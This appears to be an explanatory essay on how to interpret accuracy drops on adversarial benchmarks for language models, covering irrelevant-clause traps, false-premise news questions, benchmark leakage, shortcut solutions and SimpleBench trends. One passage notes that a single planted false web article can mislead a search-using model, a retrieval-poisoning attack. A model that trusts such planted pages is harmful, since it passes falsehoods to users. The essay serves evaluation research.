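Mirzadeh and colleagues made both kinds of change to the same school problems. They filled in a template of each problem with 50 sets of names and numbers, and added irrelevant clauses to make a separate set, GSM-NoOp. New names and numbers made almost no difference to the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama3-8B and lowered that of some other models moderately. Irrelevant clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%, far more than new names and numbers did, so altering a familiar problem can't be the whole explanation. But new names and numbers don't make a problem longer or add a number that the solution doesn't need, so they are an imperfect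 control for the clause.

Evidence since 2024 supports the effect of irrelevant clauses better than the effect of new names and numbers, little of which remained in the re-analysis by Długosz and colleagues. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released GSM-NoOp, so Qu and Gomes built their own version. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses for each template, and the researchers picked one that left the answer unchanged but was hard to dismiss. For the harmless version, they used a neutral "filler", which in the pencil problem might mention that the shop has 2 front windows.

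In 346 cases, from 25 templates, Llama-3.3-70B solved the filler version and failed the trap version of the same problem. Extra length and extra numbers are poor explanations for these failures, because the filler version had both. The count of 346 does not measure the drop, because chance alone would produce some of these cases, and the model may have failed the filler version and solved the trap version of some other problems.

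*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports how 38 models did on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. Adding the passage lowered average accuracy by 11.4 to 13.9 points, depending on the type of model, and models that reason by default lost about as many points as models that cannot reason. The paper concludes that reasoning gives no protection. That is true in points, but the reasoning models were right much more often (66.5% against 44.3%), so they lost a smaller share of their correct answers. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the passage's content from the effect of its length.

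### Newly written standard items

Adversarial items are often newer than the standard items that testers compare them with, and new items can be harder even if nobody intended it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labeled pictures that researchers had used for almost a decade. They took pictures from the original sources, followed the original labeling instructions and did not try to fool the models. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 pictures, so the margin of error was only about one point.

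The ranking of the models hardly changed between the old and new test pictures, and each point of improvement on the old set went with 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. This is evidence against the explanation that developers had spent years tuning their models to the old pictures, because later models, which had been through more tuning, should then have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of their candidate ImageNet pictures, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, even though they had tried to reproduce the original selection. An accidental difference in selection can therefore lower image classifiers' accuracy by about as many points as a deliberate red herring lowered language models' accuracy on the economics exam.

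A language model's training text may also include old benchmark questions and their answers. Memorizing these raises accuracy on standard items and so inflates the drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected this because 21 of their 25 models did better on the original problems than on a typical set of rewritten ones. Changing the numbers also lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Memorization could explain this, since a remembered answer stays right when only the names change, but a simpler explanation is that the new numbers were larger. In the re-analysis by Długosz and colleagues, only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data. Memorization may therefore explain the results of a few models, but it is a poor general explanation.

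A tester can check for both problems by writing new standard items along with the adversarial ones:

old standard − adversarial = (old standard − new standard) + (new standard − adversarial)

If accuracy is 95% on the old standard items, 88% on the new plain items and 70% on the items with the trap, the apparent drop is 25 points, but 7 of them come from the old items being easier or better known. To avoid accidental differences like the one in the picture sets, the writers can draft a single pool of plain items and choose at random which half gets the trap. The two halves will then be equally hard on average before anyone adds a trap.

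Questions about the day's news are another way to avoid memorized items. Suzgun and colleagues used stories that appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorized them. The results still need to be checked for problems other than memorization.

### Wrong answers of the predicted kind

A tester who can describe a failure mode can often predict the wrong answer it will produce, such as 185 in the kiwi problem. The tester should count how often that answer appears on the trap items and subtract how often it appears on the harmless versions. If it appears on 24 of 100 trap items and 1 of 100 harmless versions, the trap accounts for about 23 percentage points of the drop, and any further loss needs another explanation.

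The news study shows why this check matters. The four chatbots' accuracy fell from 88–96% on ordinary questions to 19–70% on altered ones, and the obvious interpretation is that they accepted the false premises. Suzgun and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write the 100 altered questions from four days of US and Canadian news, and left that model out of the comparison.

Besides containing a false premise, the altered questions add a sixth option, "insufficient information to answer" or "none of the above", to the five in an ordinary question. This option is the correct choice in all three published examples, whereas the correct option in an ordinary question states the right fact. Suzgun and colleagues also describe accuracy on the altered questions as whether the model abstains. A chatbot reluctant to choose such an option would do badly even if it recognized every false premise, and one that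 always chose it could get a perfect score.

Changing a question's format can greatly affect accuracy. When the same researchers removed the answer options from one day's ordinary questions and asked for free responses, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average, although the questions contained no traps. The altered questions had a sixth option added instead, so this figure can't be subtracted from the drops on those questions. A fairer comparison would add the sixth option to the ordinary questions too, and include some questions that have no false premise but for which the sixth option is correct.

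Suzgun and colleagues also recorded how often each chatbot explicitly flagged or corrected the false premise. They don't report how many flagged questions each chatbot got wrong, but the flagging and error rates limit how many errors could have come from accepting the premise. For example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed to flag 22 of the 100 premises, so acceptance can explain at most 22 of its 54 errors.

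| Chatbot | Correct answers out of 100 | False premises flagged | Errors | Errors that accepting the premise could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70 | 59 | 30 | At most 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 | 80 | 45 | At most 20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46 | 78 | 54 | At most 22 |
| GPT-5 | 19 | 36 | 81 | At most 64 |

More than half of the errors by Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet came after the chatbot had detected the false premise. In some of these cases, it may have pointed out the false premise and then answered the question it inferred the user meant to ask. GPT-5, by contrast, missed most of the false premises, and accepting them could explain most of its errors.

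The wrong options that the chatbots chose would be better evidence, but Suzgun and colleagues do not break them down, although many of the questions would allow it. For example, one question asks about the six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and one of its options is the article's description of the nine victims. A misled chatbot should choose that option far more often than the other wrong ones.

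The one full response they publish doesn't fit the prediction well. The question says that Jesse Jackson Jr. has died at 84 and asks for his birth name. In fact, his father, the civil-rights leader Jesse Jackson, had died. A chatbot that confused the two men might choose the option "Jesse Louis Burns", the father's birth name. GPT-5 instead looked up the son, gave his name as Jesse Louis Jackson Jr., and chose the closest option, "Jesse Louis Jackson". It was wrong not to object to the false report of his death, but it answered about the person named in the question. The correct option was "none of the above", so GPT-5 might have lost the point for accepting a name without the "Jr." even if the question had not included the false report.

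### Removing the trap or warning about it

If a trap causes errors, taking it out should restore accuracy. The filler versions do this while keeping the length and numbers of the trap items. A warning is a different test, because it leaves the item unchanged and tells the model what to look out for. Since a general reminder to be careful might improve accuracy on every item, the warning has to help more on the adversarial items:

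specific gain = (adversarial accuracy with warning − without) − (standard accuracy with warning − without)

A warning that raises adversarial accuracy from 70% to 88% and standard accuracy from 95% to 96% has a specific gain of 17 points.

This result could still be misleading if the model has only learned to ignore unusual details, so the tester should also include items where the extra clause matters. For example, if Sam buys 4 pencils at 3 dollars each, with 2 of them at half price, the total is 9 dollars, but a model that ignores the half-price clause will answer 12.

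Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to help models by putting eight solved examples before each GSM-NoOp question. In one test, the examples were versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause. In the other, they were different problems with irrelevant clauses that the solutions did not use. Neither kind of example restored the accuracy of Llama3-8B or Phi-3, though the first kind helped some weaker models a great deal.

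Mirzadeh and colleagues see this as a sign of a deep flaw in the models' reasoning, but a more limited conclusion is safer. The first test makes it unlikely that the models failed for lack of a method, because the prompt included eight solutions to the same problem. But solved examples contain no explicit instruction to ignore irrelevant details, and a clearer warning might have worked better.

A successful warning is usually more informative than a failed one, because a model may understand a warning and still be unable to act on it. Training can help where a warning fails. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on problems with distractors. Among the shorter problems, its accuracy rose almost only on those with distractors, which is the specific recovery this check requires.

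### Effects at the predicted stage of reasoning

Some theories of a failure mode also predict where in the solution a model goes wrong. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions with a method called CauTrace. The method divides reasoning into seven states, including taking in the premises, recalling facts, calculating, committing to an answer and checking it. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, score how active each state is as the model writes its response. The researchers also altered prompts, and meant each alteration to disturb one state. The alterations included misleading premises, wrong intermediate results and instructions not to check the answer.

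The intended state was the most disturbed of the seven in 15.2% to 16.6% of 500 prompt pairs per model. A random choice would be right 14.3% of the time, and the difference is within the range of chance. The intended state was among the three most disturbed in 41.8% to 49.8% of pairs, against 42.9% for random choice. Two of the three models were far enough above 42.9% to suggest a weak signal. Ding and colleagues describe identifying the exact state as unsupported.

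This result doesn't show that the alterations worked in some other way, because the probes may be too inaccurate to detect the intended effect. The models were also a poor choice for measuring a drop, because they were small versions of Qwen2.5 that succeeded on only 18% to 27% of the unaltered prompts. The alterations turned a success into a failure in only 31, 9 and 24 pairs. Ding and colleagues report large internal differences between these pairs and the rest, but they highlight the strongest of many measurements, so some of these differences would probably shrink in new data.

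Qu and Gomes had more success with irrelevant clauses. They first used pairs of problems that differed by one genuine step to look for the stage at which Llama-3.3-70B plans its calculation. The model processes text through 80 layers in sequence, and planning appeared to finish by layer 36. They then took problems that the model solved with the filler but failed with the trap. While the model worked on the trap question, they copied in its internal representation of the filler question, and they repeated this at different layers.

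Copying the representation up to layer 22 changed the model's answer as much as giving it the filler question would have. By layer 36, the effect had fallen to 10%. The trap had therefore caused the error by the time the plan was complete, before the model fills in the numbers at layer 40. Misreading the story or making an arithmetic error would not produce this pattern.

Qu and Gomes also intervened directly in the planning process by doubling the output of 134 attention heads in the planning layers, chosen because they seemed to work against using the irrelevant clause. The model then solved 51% of the trap problems it had failed. Doubling a similar number of random heads in other layers fixed 19%, probably because any disturbance acts somewhat like a second attempt. The 32-point difference is good evidence that the planning layers matter.

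The roles of individual heads are less clear, because doubling the heads that seemed to *favor* the irrelevant clause also fixed 33% of the failures. In another test, the researchers switched off both groups of heads on problems the model normally solved. Two annotators, who didn't know which heads were off, classified 91% of a sample of the resulting errors as planning errors, compared with 10% when random heads were off.

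### New items by other writers

A drop can depend on one writer's habits, a few unlucky templates or the way a team selected its items. A team can check for this by giving other writers a description of the failure mode and having them write new items without seeing the old ones or testing drafts on the models. If the description is accurate, the new items should cause a drop too.

Qu and Gomes's set is a partial test of this kind. They added new irrelevant clauses to the school problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues used, and chose the clauses by reading them, not by selecting ones that a model failed. In 720 of the wrong answers, the model's written solution used a number that appeared only in the irrelevant clause. These answers came from 37 templates, so the failure recurs across many problems but depends on the problem or the clause.

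The economics exam is a more independent test, with different problems, a different subject and newer models. Shi and colleagues had also found the effect earlier, using their own sentences. Together these studies are strong evidence that irrelevant information misleads many models. The size of the drop varies with the items and models, from about 11 points on the exam to 65% for the worst model on GSM-NoOp.

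The news study has weaker support of this kind. GPT-5's accuracy on altered questions was between 12% and 28% on each of the four days, so one bad batch can't explain its low score. But Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions for all four days, and any bias in how it writes them, such as always making the sixth option correct, would affect every batch.

### Right answers by invalid methods

The checks so far are for failures that the intended failure mode did not cause. A model can also get an item right without the skill it is meant to test, and then its accuracy hides a weakness. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for such cases in 3,528 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted a correct answer as invalid if the model had guessed, searched or relied on a remembered formula at the step the problem was meant to test. Three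 AI models judged the solutions by majority vote, and no model judged its own work.

The judges rejected the method behind 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's credited answers, 21.0% of GPT-5.5's and 44.1% of GPT-4.1's. Shortcuts were much more common on hard problems. The judges found them in 2.2% of all solutions to easy problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

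This pattern could make an accuracy drop too small. Suppose a model scores 95% on standard items and 70% on harder adversarial ones, and shortcuts produced 2% of its correct answers on the standard items and 20% on the adversarial ones. If only valid solutions count, it scores 93% and 56%, so the drop is 37 points instead of 25.

These percentages depend on what counts as invalid, which is disputable. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested primes near that value until the product matched. Ren and colleagues call this a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test. But the solution is valid. A whole number has only one factorization into primes, so a matching product proves that the answer is right.

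The judges also made errors on 300 solutions that experts had labeled, missing 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagging 17% of the valid solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. But with those error rates, the judges would undercount shortcuts only if more than about 30% of solutions actually used them, because below that level false alarms would outnumber misses. The 2.2% rate on easy problems suggests that false alarms are rarer there, but the figures for the best models could still be too high.

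Ren and colleagues ran a more convincing test, in which they told three models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up on a problem. With the strictest instructions, the share of solutions that judges flagged as shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from flagged solutions, but some was lost because the models also gave up on physics problems that they could otherwise solve.

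A model can also answer a trap item correctly without noticing the trap. Grok 4 answered at least 11 of the altered news questions correctly without flagging the false premise. It may have chosen "insufficient information" just because its search found nothing useful. A tester has to read a sample of the correct responses as well as the wrong ones to find such cases.

### What each check rules out

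Each check excludes different explanations, so a drop that passes one of them can still have another cause.

| Check | Result that supports the intended failure mode | Rival explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Make a harmless change of the same size | Accuracy falls much less than it does with the trap | Extra length, extra numbers or unfamiliar wording |
| Write new standard items | The drop remains when the standard items are equally new | Memorized standard items, or old items that happen to be easier |
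| Predict the wrong answer | The predicted answer is much more common on trap items than on harmless versions | Random slips, trouble with the answer format or general difficulty |
| Remove the trap or warn about it | Accuracy recovers mainly on adversarial items, and the model still uses similar details when they matter | Lack of the basic skill, or a general gain from being more careful |
| Look for the effect at the predicted stage | Changes at that stage cause or repair the errors, and similar changes elsewhere do so much less | A failure at another stage, such as misreading or arithmetic |
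| Have other writers make new items | A drop appears again without selecting items by model errors | One writer's habits, a bad batch or luck in selection |
| Read the correct responses | The model reached its right answers by valid methods | Shortcuts or lucky choices that hide the weakness |

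## What a drop says about ordinary use, model rankings and newer models

A drop that passes these checks is good evidence that a model has a particular weakness. It doesn't show how often the weakness causes errors in ordinary use, because the test maker decided how many adversarial items to write, and users might send similar queries every day or almost never.

### How often the failure occurs in use

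Let *q* be the share of real queries that resemble the adversarial items. With S and A again standing for standard and adversarial accuracy, the accuracy that users can expect is a weighted average:

expected accuracy = (1 − *q*) × S + *q* × A

A model might have 95% accuracy on standard items and 40% on adversarial ones. If 1% of real queries are adversarial, its expected accuracy is 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 40 ≈ 94.5%. If 20% are, it is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84%. The same 55-point drop lowers expected accuracy for users by about half a point in the first case and 11 points in the second.

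The share of adversarial queries also affects what a developer should fix first. At 1%, adversarial queries cause about 0.6 of the 5.6 errors in every 100 queries, or 11%. At 20%, they cause 12 of 16 errors, or 75%.

To estimate *q*, someone has to read a sample of real queries and count those of the adversarial kind. If there are 10 in a sample of 1,000, the 95% interval for *q* runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and expected accuracy is between 94.0% and 94.7%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

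The accuracies are a bigger source of doubt. Items that someone revised until models failed them are probably more misleading than the queries users write by accident, so accuracy on real queries of this kind may be well above 40%. The share *q* can also change over time because, as Bowman and Dahl point out, the questions people ask a product depend on what they think it can do. An old estimate goes out of date as users come to trust a model with new tasks.

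A failure that is rare on average can still be common for some people. If 1% of all queries are adversarial and they all come from 5% of users, a fifth of those users' queries are adversarial. Those users get 84% accuracy, while everyone else gets 95%.

Averages are also a poor guide when someone can deliberately trigger the failure. In the Synthetic Web test, a single false article eliminated most of GPT-5's correct answers. Such articles may be rare on the real web, but a person who wants to mislead users about one subject can write one and try to get it ranked first. For questions on that subject, *q* could then be close to 100%.

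The harm from each error matters too. If a service answers a million queries a day and 1% of them are adversarial, a weakness that lowers accuracy by only about half a point would produce about 6,000 wrong answers a day. That may be tolerable for film recommendations but not for drug doses. Kelly and colleagues argue that many automated workflows and critical tasks can include language models only if people are highly confident that the models will not fail.

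### Comparing two models by their drops

A model with a larger drop can still be the better model overall. In this invented example, model A has a larger drop than model B but is more accurate on both standard and adversarial items, so it is the better choice for any mix of the two.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Drop | Expected accuracy if *q* is 1% | Expected accuracy if *q* is 40% |
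|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 94.8% | 85.0% |
| B | 75% | 60% | 15 points | 74.9% | 69.0% |
| C | 97% | 50% | 47 points | 96.5% | 78.2% |
| D | 92% | 65% | 27 points | 91.7% | 81.2% |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o were like A and B in the Synthetic Web test. GPT-5's accuracy fell more than GPT-4o's but was higher in both conditions.

The choice between C and D depends on the queries. C is better on standard items and D on adversarial ones, and the two are equal when

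*q* = difference in standard accuracy ÷ difference in drops = 5 ÷ 20 = 25%

Below that share, C makes fewer errors, and above it, D does. Someone who ranks the models by drop, or by adversarial accuracy alone, would always choose D over C.

Rankings are even less reliable when the benchmark consists of items that one model, the adversary, got wrong. Bowman and Dahl note that a new model can top such a leaderboard either by making fewer errors than the adversary or by making different ones. Suppose the adversary fails 100 of 1,000 items, and those 100 become the benchmark. One new model also fails 100 of the 1,000, but only 10 of them are on the benchmark, so it scores 90%. Another fails 60, all of them on the benchmark, so it scores 40%. The second model scores 50 points lower on the benchmark even though it is more accurate on the full 1,000 items (94% against 90%).

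Bowman and Dahl warn that adversarial filtering rewards researchers for building models that are different without being better. A team could, for example, avoid the training data of the model used for filtering so that its model makes different mistakes. Filtering can also leave models' scores so close that chance changes their order, as it probably did in some of the AFLite rankings.

### The dispute over adversarial test sets

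These problems are part of a wider disagreement about whether adversarial items should replace ordinary benchmarks. The benchmark suite Dynabench recruits a broad group of people to write items that fool a reference model. According to its documentation, as quoted by Bowman and Dahl, ordinary benchmarks "saturate" and "have artifacts", researchers "overfit" on them, and they "can be deceiving".

On this view, fixed test sets miss weaknesses because a model can do well on them through shortcuts or years of tuning. Repeated rounds of searching for errors and training better models are meant to find those weaknesses. Adversarial NLI used this approach and gives the defenders some support, because writers kept finding errors even as errors became harder to find.

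Bowman and Dahl object that adversarial sets guarantee low scores while obscuring the abilities that a benchmark should measure. They point out that if a model makes any errors, someone can build a benchmark entirely from those errors. Even a model that is right 99% of the time would score 0% on such a benchmark.

They also argue that this kind of selection removes from the test the skills the adversary already has. If the adversary handles negation perfectly, no item that depends only on negation will remain. A later model that handles negation badly will then lose no points for it, although the task requires that skill.

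The two sides agree about much of the problem. Bowman and Dahl accept that models reach the top of standard benchmarks while failing simple tests of the same skills, and that experts can easily find these failures. They doubt that fixing them would noticeably raise scores on a saturated benchmark. They call the concerns behind adversarial selection justified, but want to address them by improving ordinary benchmarks, with items that cover the full range of the task, more careful labels, many more items, and separate tests for social bias.

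They estimate, optimistically, that a set of 500,000 simple language-inference items with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. They suggest that experts could add items to an existing crowdsourced set to cover gaps or counter its shortcuts, which would require less new material.

Bowman and Dahl also think occasional adversarial competitions could be useful alongside regular tests on an ordinary benchmark. People would search for valid errors in several models and measure how hard they are to find in each one. For example, they might need 10 tries per error for one model and 40 for another. This comparison is fairer than one based on a single model's errors because people search for errors in every model separately.

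Bowman and Dahl's objection is strongest against leaderboards that rank models only on items selected for errors. It applies less to matched pairs whose maker keeps every altered item, whether or not models fail it, because selection then doesn't guarantee a low score. They still consider expert-written sets useful for diagnosing particular failures, though not for setting a field's overall priorities. A benchmark can combine a broad standard set to estimate performance on the task with a separate adversarial subset to diagnose failures.

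### What a shrinking drop can mean

Repeated rounds are necessary partly because adversarial items become less adversarial over time. TrickMe's AdvScore, for instance, fell sharply as newer models appeared. If an old model had a 30-point drop on a published adversarial subset and its successor has a 5-point drop, the smaller drop could have several explanations.

The developer may have fixed the weakness, in which case the trap should no longer work on users' queries either.

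The items, or many others like them, may have entered the training data. A model that has seen the exact items can repeat their answers. If it has seen only similar items, it may have learned to handle that format without learning the more general skill, so it could still fail when the same trap appears in a different form.

Alternatively, the items may have been selected to target only older models. Such selection can pick out errors peculiar to one model, as it did with GPT-3 in TruthfulQA. A newer model may do well on these items without being better in general, because it makes different errors.

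### The Alice in Wonderland problems

A small family of puzzles provides a good test of these explanations. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, tested many models on the "Alice in Wonderland" (AIW) problems, the first of which they had made public in May 2024. One version is:

> Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

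The answer is 7, because Alice is his sister too. Someone who forgets to count Alice will answer 6. The researchers made variations by changing only the numbers, which should not affect the difficulty.

Most models at the time got less than 40% right, and many were close to zero. The best were GPT-4o (58.9%), Claude 3 Opus (50.7%) and GPT-4 (48.0%). Scores differed greatly between variations. Over 60 attempts at each, GPT-4 almost never solved one variation and almost always solved another, so its average depends heavily on which numbers the researchers chose for the variations.

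To rule out simpler causes, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the facts about Alice's family but asked different questions, such as how many girls there are in total. That question has the same answer as the original but doesn't require working out which girls are the brother's sisters. Models that failed the original did well on this one, so trouble with the numbers or the arithmetic is unlikely to explain their failures.

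Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the puzzle became public, and solved it almost every time. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but much worse on a version that mentions both and was not public before the model's release. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the published puzzle had leaked into the training data.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on examples generated from the original template and showed that leakage could produce this pattern. The model's accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original variations. It also did well on the version with Bob alone but still did poorly on the version with both names.

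Claude's near-perfect score on the published puzzle was a poor guide to its accuracy on a close variant, but this experiment doesn't show that leakage explains the results. A month is a short time for a new puzzle to reach a model's training data, although Claude could have learned from older puzzles of the same kind. The version with both names may also be somewhat harder than the original.

Models trained to reason at length did better. To reduce the risk of leakage, Nezhurina and colleagues tested both kinds of model on three other versions of the problem, including one about friends instead of siblings. Averaged over all three, large conventional models stayed well below 20%, while o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%, and their accuracy differed little between variations. DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.8% on the friends version, but its accuracy still changed a lot when the numbers in the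 problem changed.

Leakage can't be ruled out for the OpenAI models, whose training data is secret. It is a weaker explanation for s1.1-32B, an open model whose extra training used a small set of reasoning examples unrelated to these puzzles. That model scored 69.8% on the friends version, so reasoning training seems to have partly fixed the weakness.

Models also rank differently on the puzzles. A version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat s1.1-32B on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, 72.6% to 64.7%, but scored 0.3% on the friends version. Guessing small numbers would score higher, which suggests that the model consistently makes the same mistake. Six variations of a single puzzle are too few to show which model reasons better in general, and Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems lack variety.

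All these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how today's models would do. The closest recent evidence is Humanity's First Exam, where the top models nearly always solve an easy question on a single attempt but are less likely to solve every variation of it on every attempt. Its questions are different and many involve images, so the comparison with the AIW puzzles is rough. It suggests that the best models are still somewhat inconsistent, though far less so than GPT-4 was on those puzzles.

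### SimpleBench from 2024 to 2026

SimpleBench has a longer record. It is a set of multiple-choice questions about space and time, social situations and misleading wording, written to be easy for people and hard for the models of 2024. According to the *SimpleBench* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, there are 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average accuracy over five runs. The standard prompt tells the model to choose "the most realistic answer", which may serve as a mild warning about tricks.

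The benchmark has no standard items, so it can't measure an accuracy drop. Models can instead be compared with nine people, who averaged 83.7%. At launch, the best of 13 models was OpenAI's o1-preview, with 41.7%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4%, 14 points ahead of the next model. *SimpleBench* (2026), a record of the leaderboard on September 8, 2026, by the browser company Tabbit, lists Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra Pro above the human average.

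| Date | Highest-scoring model | Score | Human average minus model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch (2024) | o1-preview | 41.7% | 42.0 points |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% | 7.3 points |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | −2.9 points |

In mid-November 2026, the introduction on SimpleBench's website still listed Claude Fable as the top model, at 81.9%, and placed people ahead of models. The introduction may be out of date, because Tabbit's record from September lists four models above 81.9%. But Tabbit could not recheck its figures against the original source.

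The human average is too imprecise to show whether models or people are ahead. Tabbit reports that the nine people answered 25 questions each, or 225 in total. Even if all the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points. The best models have therefore caught up with the people tested, but their 2.9-point lead is too small to show that they do better than people in general.

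Random guessing would average 16.7%. GPT-4o scored about the same, at 17.8%, while GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, low enough to suggest that traps were steering it toward wrong options. Corrected for guessing, the best score rose from 30% at launch to 84% in September 2026.

Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 got 53.2% in November 2025, compared with 56.7% for GPT-5, but a difference of 3.5 points on 213 questions could easily be due to chance.

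The reason the scores rose so much is less clear. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored above 80% by September 2026. Improvement across all three developers would fit a real gain in everyday reasoning, but they could also all have trained on trick questions, which are widely available online.

Newly written easy questions could help separate these explanations. The high single-attempt scores on Humanity's First Exam are some evidence of real improvement, but that exam overlaps little with SimpleBench because Kelly and colleagues included only four families of questions on common sense and basic physics, and two on cause and effect.

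### What fresh items of the same type would reveal

A direct test would use about 200 new SimpleBench questions, written to the original specification without trying drafts on any model. People would check the answer keys, and the questions would stay private until the test was over. The testers would then give the questions to a current model and an old one. They would need the old model because the new questions might be easier or harder than the originals.

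DeepSeek-R1 would be a suitable old model because its weights are public, so anyone can still run the version that scored 30.9%. Suppose it also scores 31% on the new questions, which would suggest the two sets are equally hard. If a current model scores 87% on both the old and new questions, its improvement carries over to questions it can't have seen. If it scores only 60% on the new ones, then 27 points of its 56-point lead over DeepSeek-R1 were specific to the old questions. With about 200 questions in each set, a difference of less than 7 or 8 points could be due to chance.

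New questions in the same format could still miss a model that has learned the format. The testers should therefore also write items that use the same trap in a different form, as Nezhurina and colleagues did when they moved their puzzle from siblings to friends. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation for the high score | Published items | New items in the same format | New items with the same trap in a different form |
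|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness was fixed | High | High | High |
| The exact items entered training | High | Low | Low |
| The type of item entered training | High | High | Low |

The small Llama model trained on Alice puzzles fits the last row. It could solve the puzzle when Bob replaced Alice, but did poorly on a very similar version that mentions both. The old model needs to be tested on the different form too, because a low score there might only mean that the new items are harder.

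High scores in all three columns can mean that a weakness has been fixed, or that the items targeted only older models. Testers can distinguish the two by checking how other models from the same period as the adversary did on the published items. If most of them failed too, the weakness was general. If they did well from the start, the items probably captured errors peculiar to the adversary.

A fresh search for errors in the current model would provide information that old adversarial items can't. The item writers would record how many tries they need to find each valid error, as in the competitions that Bowman and Dahl propose. If they needed 5 tries per error with the old model and need 50 with the new one, errors have become harder to find in general. If they still need 5, the new model has other weaknesses that are just as easy to find, even if it solves every published item.
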